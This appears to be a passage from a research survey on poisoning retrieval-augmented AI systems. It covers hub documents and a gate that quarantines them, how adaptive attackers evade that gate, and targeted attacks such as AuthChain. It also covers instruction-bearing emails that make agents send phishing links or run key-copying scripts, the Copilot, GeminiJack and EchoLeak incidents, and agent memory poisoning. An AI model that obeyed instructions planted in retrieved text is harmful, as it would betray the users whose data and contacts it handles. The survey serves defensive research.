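| 16 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

A hub built for one subject, with no penalty for matching queries on others, still reaches a fifth of all queries because embeddings of different subjects point in similar directions. Raising that penalty makes the hub harder to detect but also reduces its reach within the target subject. When the penalty is high enough that the hubness test misses about two-thirds of the hubs, each one reaches only 7% of the queries it was built for.

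Pathak and Sharma count a hub as effective if it reaches at least 20% of its subject's queries, and the gate caught at least 92.5% of such hubs. This cut-off makes the gate look somewhat better than it is, because on some models a realistic text hub may fall below 20% and be counted as harmless. One GASLITE passage captured 5% of a subject's queries on aMPNet and 12% on MiniLM.

The result also depends on the embedding model. At the same setting, the gate caught every subject hub on four of five models, but only 58% on e5-large-v2. On a model from the same family, one GASLITE passage captured 43% of a subject's queries. An operator would need to test the gate with planted hubs under its own embedding model before relying on it.

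Pathak and Sharma also used HotFlip to write passages whose embeddings came close to the ideal vectors, with an average cosine of 0.864. In five runs with different random seeds, the gate caught 100%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 79% of them, an average of 91%. A passage further from its ideal vector enters the top ten for fewer probes, which makes it harder for the gate to detect. It should also be retrieved for fewer users, so some of the passages the gate missed pose less of a threat than the percentages suggest.

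### Which harmless documents go into quarantine

The gate held back 1.2% of randomly chosen documents, 1.1% of definitions and overviews, and none of the Wikipedia articles. It also held back 86% of natural hubs, and 94% of those in the web corpus.

These figures mostly describe the same documents. Pathak and Sharma defined natural hubs as the most-retrieved 1% of the corpus and set the threshold so that about 1% of harmless documents would exceed it. Both rules select the top of the same ranking, and differ mainly because the probes are only a sample of the queries. Of 10,000 ordinary uploads, about 120 would go into quarantine. If natural hubs are 1% of the uploads, about 86 of those 120 would be natural hubs.

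The reviewer therefore works mostly on the documents that users see most. Loading a million documents through the gate would require about 12,000 reviews, or 400 hours at two minutes each. Cisco's 0.1% alert budget would require 33 hours, but for every scan, whereas the gate examines each document once.

Using a company's own questions as probes could cause more false alarms, because employees ask the same things repeatedly. If one question in 500 is about parental leave, roughly 11 of the 5,571 probes will be too. A well-written new page on parental leave would rank in the top ten for most of them, and the test would quarantine it because it answers a common question. Removing near-identical probes would reduce these false alarms. Raising the threshold would too, but it would let stronger hubs into the index.

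The threshold of 0.0007 is also specific to a corpus of 100,000 documents. In a corpus of 538 chunks, like the textbook in *RAGRouter-Bench*, the average chunk would enter the top ten of 104 probes, so the operator would have to recalibrate the threshold.

### What the gate costs

Scoring a document takes one comparison per probe, whatever the size of the corpus. It took 0.14 to 0.27 milliseconds at every size up to a million vectors, while the time to insert a document into HNSW, a widely used graph-based index, grew from 1.4 to 6.2 milliseconds. (Beyond 100,000 the researchers filled the index with synthetic vectors, which is adequate for timing.)

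The gate also has to keep its entry scores current, because each admitted document may raise the entry scores of some probes and each deletion may lower some. The software keeps a buffer of each probe's best matches, so it rarely has to search the corpus again. The gate added 3.1% to the median time for adding a document, and scoring accounted for 0.6 percentage points of that. The slowdown was greater when eight threads added documents at once, with throughput falling by 29%, from 4,951 to 3,523 documents a second. All these measurements come from one laptop.

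HNSW finds most of the true nearest neighbours but not all of them, so entry scores taken from it are slightly wrong. Using these scores instead of exact ones changed 72 of about 6,000 decisions. Of those 72, 58 involved natural hubs and none involved a planted hub.

### Does it help to count within each subject?

Cisco's team disagrees with Pathak and Sharma about hubs aimed at one subject. Chang and colleagues recommend scoring each category separately. In the tests reported in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, only a scan restricted to the right subject found the targeted hubs within its budget.

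Pathak and Sharma built a per-subject version of their gate and compared it with the global one. In the main test it caught no additional hubs on any of the five embedding models. When they repeated the vector tests with five random seeds, the per-subject gate gained 6.5 points in one run, 2.5 in another and nothing in the other three. On text hubs it did worse in four of five runs, catching 85% on average against the global gate's 91%. On MiniLM, the model whose embeddings point in the most varied directions, it also quarantined 33% of the definitions and overviews.

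They attribute this to anisotropy. Because all subjects occupy much the same part of the embedding space, a document that dominates one subject also comes up for questions on others, which raises its global count. The sweep supports this, but the low threshold probably matters as much. Suppose 60 of the 5,571 probes concern a subject, and a hub enters the top ten for 59% of them and for no other probes. It still appears in about 35 top tens, nearly nine times the number needed for quarantine. The low threshold would also explain why the per-subject gate added nothing on MiniLM, where anisotropy is weakest.

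Much of the disagreement comes from how the two systems decide what to review. In Cisco's test the operator reviewed only ten items, and all ten were universal hubs. A gate with a fixed threshold reviews every document that scores above it, so a strong hub cannot push out a weaker one. The universal hubs were also much harder to outrank than the natural hubs in a real corpus. When Pathak and Sharma ran Cisco's scanner on their own corpus, its per-subject mode found no extra hubs and separated the planted hubs from ordinary documents about half as clearly as the global mode.

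Cisco's warning still applies to anyone who reviews a short list. Both teams accept that a global count can miss a hub in a narrow subject. Pathak and Sharma found such a case in the COVID-19 documents of their main corpus, which form a tight, isolated group with only 50 queries. If about half of those queries serve as probes, a hub that reaches one in eight of them appears in only three top-ten lists and goes undetected. Counting within the subject made detection worse here, because a few genuine documents take most of the places in those lists, so a hub doesn't stand out.

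The gate's chance of catching GASLITE's passages also depends on the number of probes on the subject they target. The top tens of 5,571 probes can contain at most 0.63% of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, so an operator could quarantine every document that enters even one top ten and keep false alarms below 1%. A passage that captures 43% of vaccine queries would enter 2.4 top tens on average, giving the gate about a 91% chance of catching it. For the rarest of GASLITE's eight subjects, the chance falls to about 40%.

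### Attackers who know about the gate

The June paper did not test attackers who adapt to the gate or who spread an attack over several documents. Two months later, *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) gave the attacker full knowledge of the gate and its probes. The gate still stopped a single broad hub, but it missed several documents that all targeted one question, because each was retrieved for too few probes to look suspicious. Ten such documents took essentially all ten places in the target question's results.

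These documents are not hubs, since nobody who asks about something else would see them. Testing each batch of new documents together also failed. It reduced the attacker's share from ten places to 4.5 on average, and any setting strict enough to remove the rest also rejected every legitimate batch. In a test that uses only documents and probes, a planted group around an unusual question looks like a genuine upload on a niche subject. A trained classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

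Search logs can help tell a planted group of documents from a genuine new subject, because many people ask about a new subject, while a planted group comes up almost only for its one target question. A detector that used this difference caught every attack at the same false-alarm rate, but it can work only after the documents have gone live. Pathak and Sharma expect it to be weaker when the target question is popular.

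### Checking where a document came from

In both papers, Pathak and Sharma suggest using provenance, a record of who supplied a document, for cases the gate cannot settle. A natural hub from the company's own legal department can go in, while a document with the same score from an anonymous upload can wait for a reviewer. Pathak and Sharma did not build a gate that combines the hubness score with provenance.

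He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a strict provenance filter on UK building regulations. The filter withheld the text of any document that was not on a list of approved files. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not measurably fall, except in one variant of the system, which lost 32 points. The filter does not check what a document says, so it treats a genuine new amendment the same way as a poisoned file.

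It was also incomplete. The system, LightRAG, answers from both text chunks and a graph of facts extracted from them. When He left a genuine amendment off the list of approved files, its wording still reached the language model in 14 of 16 cases through descriptions in the graph, which carry no record of their source. Poisoned text took the same route. A check before indexing would block this route because the system would never extract facts from an unapproved file.

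*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) shows formally that if a defence checks only signatures, an insider with a valid signing key succeeds as often as with no defence at all. A hub score would not help if the insider only changed a number. Raising a tax deduction by $50,000 in one passage left its embedding almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original, so the altered passage would get practically the same hub score as the genuine one.

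Source and content checks also take longer than a hub score, so an operator has to decide whether new documents are searchable in the meantime. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that clean documents took 6.3 seconds to become searchable when checks came first, compared with 3 milliseconds when documents were searchable at once. Their compromise makes a document searchable immediately but hides it if no check has cleared it by a deadline. When checks were running late, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7, but it also hid some clean documents until their checks finished. A six-second delay hardly matters for a company's manuals, so checking first is the simpler choice there.

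## What a retrieved poisoned document does to the answers

A planted document can pass every check and reach the top-k without affecting the user. The language model also has to act on it, and it may instead rely on the genuine passages beside it or on what it learned in training. For any set of questions,

share of answers changed = share of questions that retrieve the document × share of those on which the model follows it

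A hub rate measures only how often a poisoned document is retrieved, not how often the model follows it once retrieved. Both rates can be high, as when Llama3-8B gave Phantom's hostile opinion every time the search returned the document, but they can also differ widely.

### One document for one question

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests AuthChain, a black-box attack that plants one document to change the answer to one question. The attacker chooses the question and a wrong answer, and GPT-4 writes a document that states the wrong answer, links it to everything the question mentions, and attributes it to a suitable institution with a recent date.

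The tests used 100 questions from each of three sets and the full corpora, with Contriever as the embedding model and five documents retrieved per question (k = 5). The comparison attack, PoisonedRAG, puts the question at the start of a text supporting the attacker's claim. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the poisoned document reached the top five and the percentage for which the answer contained the attacker's claim, averaged over six language models.

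| Question set | PoisonedRAG, in top five | PoisonedRAG, answer changed | AuthChain, in top five | AuthChain, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 100 | 59.5 | 98 | 87.0 |
| MS MARCO | 93 | 44.8 | 91 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions | 97 | 56.2 | 94 | 77.8 |

PoisonedRAG's documents reached the top five slightly more often than AuthChain's but changed far fewer answers. Nearly all of AuthChain's advantage therefore comes from how the model responds to the passage after retrieval.

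In a separate experiment, the researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval and mixed poisoned documents with correct ones. When half the documents were correct, GPT-4o answered 17.9% of questions wrongly if the poisoned text only replaced the correct answer with a false one, and 55.5% if it also cited an authority. When three-quarters were correct, the rates fell to 2.5% and 46.1%. A plain false claim is much less effective when genuine passages contradict it, and a single planted chunk in the top five results usually appears with four genuine passages.

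Rewording the questions changed AuthChain's success rate by at most six percentage points, so the attack does not depend on the user's exact wording. Context had a larger effect. When the question came at the end of a longer conversation on the same subject, the success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90% to 54–61%. It also fell to 25–60% under InstructRAG, which has the model write out its reasons from the retrieved passages, and to 11–52% under AstuteRAG, which checks the passages against the model's own knowledge.

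### A hundred planted documents and a hundred unrelated questions

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 attack that also plants one document per question. The researchers observed that models often reject text that flatly contradicts what they know, so their document accepts the correct answer as the old record and then reports a correction to it. Before writing the document, the attacker asks the target system six questions to learn which sources it trusts. The documents average 40 words, and each has its target question as the title.

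The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with Contriever and k = 5, again as percentages of 100 questions per set. The last two columns show how often two other attacks changed the answer in the same tests. One is AuthChain, and the other is a document that simply orders the model to give the wrong answer.

| Question set | Document in top five | Answer changed | AuthChain | Plain command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
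| Natural Questions | 97 | 82 | 58 | 49 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 82 | 63 | 56 |
| MS MARCO | 99 | 40 | 33 | 48 |

On MS MARCO, the search returned the poisoned document for 99 questions, but the model adopted its claim for only 40. The system had answered 87 of these questions correctly before the attack, compared with 66 and 68 on the other two sets, so the genuine passages probably gave the model stronger evidence against the planted claim. On Natural Questions, a document that only asserted the wrong answer reached the top five every time and changed 55% of the answers. The full version reached the top five slightly less often but changed 82%.

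AuthChain's rates here are well below the published ones, which were 76 to 85% for the earlier Llama3-8B. Stricter scoring probably explains part of the gap. *One Shot Dominance* counted any answer that contained the attacker's words, even if the model mentioned the claim only to dismiss it. Zhao and colleagues had another language model decide whether the answer endorsed the claim, and a manual check of 150 of its decisions found 98% correct. The language models and the generated documents also differ between the two studies.

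To check for side effects, the group planted the documents for all 100 Natural Questions targets at once among 2.7 million passages, then asked 100 unrelated questions from the same set. No planted document reached the top five for any question, though with only 100 questions, the true rate at which this happens could still be as high as 3.7%. The number of correct answers fell from 62 to 61.

Poisoned documents written as ordinary readable text and aimed at one question are very effective on that question. They did not also become hubs, even on Contriever, the model most vulnerable to universal hubs.

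*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, similarly separates targeted attacks, including AuthChain and Phantom, from untargeted ones that try to influence answers across many queries. Its untargeted examples include UniC-RAG, which optimises a small shared set of texts for clusters of queries. As with the hubs in earlier sections, UniC-RAG's coverage depends on how well the attacker's sample queries represent what users ask.

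### A command that fits any question

A hub document is retrieved for many unrelated questions, so it needs a message that works for all of them, such as an order to refuse, recommend a product or send an email, rather than a false answer to one question. Chang, Bao and colleagues give the best measurements of how often models obey such orders after an ordinary search in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026). They point out that earlier tests of indirect prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model will read, mostly assumed that the search had already returned the text.

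The planted text consists of a short prefix, which gets it retrieved, and the instruction. In this black-box attack, the attacker can request embeddings but cannot see the corpus. For each question, the method samples 5,000 ten-token prefixes, keeps the 20% closest to the question, makes their tokens more likely in the next sample, and repeats this 30 times. With OpenAI's small embedding model, the attack costs about $0.21 per question.

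Across 11 corpora of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, the instruction alone never reached the top five. With a prefix of five to ten tokens, it reached the top five for nearly every question on seven of the corpora. MS MARCO and ArguAna needed about 15 tokens to exceed 80% of questions. Corpus size made no visible difference, but the entry score, which a document must beat to reach the top five, did. On MS MARCO it averaged 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. This document has to beat the entry score of only one question, whereas a hub has to beat those of thousands of different questions with a single embedding.

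In the main RAG test, the instruction was to answer "Yes" to every question. Across 12 open language models and 11 corpora, it worked on about 65% of questions on average, from 35% for the base version of Llama 3 3B to 83% for Qwen3 0.6B. Versions of Llama 3 trained to follow instructions complied more often than the base versions. Because the instruction does not depend on the question's subject, these rates are a rough guide to how often a hub could control the answer once retrieved. However, a prefix tied each test document to its question, and a hub would have no such link.

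The researchers also planted malicious emails in the mailbox of a user from the Enron corpus, one for each of ten common questions about the mailbox, and had AI agents answer the questions. The table shows results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when the email opened with both the optimised prefix and the question.

| What the email tried to make the agent do | Email in top five | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
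| Give the attacker's answer | 100% | 16% |
| Send every contact a phishing link | 98% | 98% |
| Run a script that copies private keys, single agent | 100% | 2% |
| Run the same kind of script, team of agents | 100% | 80% |

The search returned the email almost every time, so a retrieval test alone would have rated all four attacks as equally dangerous, but their success rates ranged from 2 to 98%. The paper suggests that the script ran so often in the team because the agent that executes code sees neither the email nor the user's question and trusts code from a teammate.

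All the paper's experiments used public datasets and the researchers' own set-ups, although its title refers to attacks "in the Wild". The researchers did not test systems that combine embedding search with word matching or that reorder results with a second model.

A poisoned document retrieved for many questions can do more damage than a more persuasive one retrieved for only a few. Suppose, hypothetically, that users ask an assistant 10,000 questions a month, and that 20 of them are the question an attacker has targeted. A document that changes 80% of those 20 answers produces 16 wrong ones. A hub whose command the model obeys half the time changes as many answers at a hub rate of 0.32%, about three times that of Pathak and Sharma's median natural hub. At a hub rate of 20%, it would change 1,000 answers.

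### Documents close to the genuine results

Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, found that a poisoned document's position in the embedding space also affects how strongly it sways the answer. For each question, they wrote five poisoned documents supporting the same wrong answer, then compared the one closest to the average embedding of the genuine results with the one farthest from it. To isolate the effect on the model, they put the document directly into the retrieved set, next to the question at the end of the prompt.

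Normally, a language model processing one passage can attend to every earlier passage in the prompt, so a poisoned passage can affect how the model represents a genuine one. SDAG, the paper's own defence, blocks this attention between passages. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 Natural Questions for which the answer contained the attacker's claim, with five passages retrieved by E5.

| Language model | Normal attention, near | Normal attention, far | SDAG, near | SDAG, far |
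|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 42 | 39 | 23 | 15 |
| Qwen 7B | 51 | 46 | 31 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 53 | 33 | 23 |

Near documents did better in every row, but under normal attention the gap was only three to five points. A second analysis divided the questions by whether the poisoned document was farther from the genuine results than those results were from each other. With E5 and normal attention, the attack succeeded on 34% of questions in the distant group and 39% in the near group. With BM25, it succeeded on 53% and 51%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the two groups contain different questions, which may not be equally hard.

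A generic hub would usually lie much farther from the genuine results than any document in this test, where even the far ones were written for the right question. If the trend continues at larger distances, a factual claim in a hub should change the answer less often than one in a document written for the question. But the gap was small, so there is little reason to expect distance alone to protect a system. The experiment also did not test commands, whose effect may not depend on subject.

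SDAG widened the gap to between eight and ten points, so it might work especially well against off-topic hubs. It also helps against a single poisoned document. On HotpotQA with Llama and five passages, one such document succeeded on 68% of questions normally, 70% with RAGDefender, a filter that relies on similarities between documents, and 41% with SDAG. However, SDAG reduced accuracy without an attack until the researchers briefly retrained the model. Operators also need control over the model's attention to use SDAG, which rules out models available only through a company's servers.

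### The Copilot and Gemini incidents

Cisco's announcement of its hub scanner cites incidents in Microsoft and Google products as evidence of the threat from planted documents. Zenity Labs' August 2024 blog post *RAG Poisoning* describes the Microsoft case, a demonstration on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails and files. In the scenario, an employee wants a colleague to believe that Tamir Sharbat, the post's author, will be Microsoft's next chief executive. She writes a Word file that opens with the question she expects him to ask, adds supporting text from a language model, and shares the file with him. Copilot indexes the file even if he doesn't open it, and when he asks the question, it names Sharbat.

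The file worked because it matched one expected question, not because of hubness. PoisonedRAG uses the same approach. The post shows one successful answer and gives no success rate. Copilot displayed the source, so an attentive user could have seen who wrote the file.

The Google case, GeminiJack, was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, the company's assistant for businesses. Researchers at Noma Security found it in June 2025 and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, and Google has since fixed it. An attacker could put instructions in a shared document, calendar invitation or email, and the assistant would follow them when an employee's search brought the item up. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives the example of an employee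 searching for their company's budgets. Here too the planted item matched the subject of the search, so the attack didn't need a hub document.

EchoLeak, another attack on Copilot, did try to reach many questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that an email at a single point in the embedding space would be close to only a few prompts, even if the attacker had researched what the victim was likely to ask. The researchers therefore sent one long email that the system would split into many chunks, each covering a different workplace subject and carrying the instructions. They called this RAG spraying, and Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

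Spraying covers the embedding space with many ordinary points instead of building one hub. It needs no access to the embedding model, which Microsoft had not disclosed. Like other attacks spread over several texts, it could go unnoticed if defenders count retrievals per chunk, but adding up the counts by source document might reveal it. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. All three cases were researchers' demonstrations, and none used a hub.

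### Agent memory

Many assistants now store facts and past conversations and retrieve them later. Microsoft (2026) describes memories that hold a user's preferences, details of past projects and explicit instructions, and warns that anyone who can insert a false memory gains lasting influence over later conversations. These memories are often stored in a small embedding index, which can also have hubs.

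*Hub-based memory poisoning*, Root's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, examines an attacker who does not know what the agent will be asked. The attacker needs the stored conversations and must know the type of memory system and how it retrieves. The method selects up to k existing conversations that lie closest to the hubs of the memory. These conversations are retrieved for a wide range of later questions and, much like the Black-Hole vectors, displace more relevant memories. This makes the agent's answers worse overall without the model having to believe a false claim.

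The thesis tests the idea in two stages. In Stage A, the attacker has privileged access and injects vectors directly, which sets an upper limit on the attack's effect. In Stage B, the attacker must use realistic text, which the memory system embeds itself. As with GASLITE's ideal vectors and text passages, the share of the Stage A effect that survives in Stage B probably depends on the embedding model. In the abstract, Root calls the attack effective but does not quantify the loss.

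Starting from existing conversations may ease the difficulty that limited GASLITE, because they are real texts that already lie close to hubs. Memory stores are also small. With 500 stored conversations and k = 5, an average conversation is retrieved for 1% of questions, 100 times the average for a corpus of 100,000 chunks at k = 10, and a conversation near a hub would be retrieved more often still. Because Root's attack selects up to k conversations, it can fill the whole result list, so its effect on the answers is an upper limit for the effect of one planted memory.
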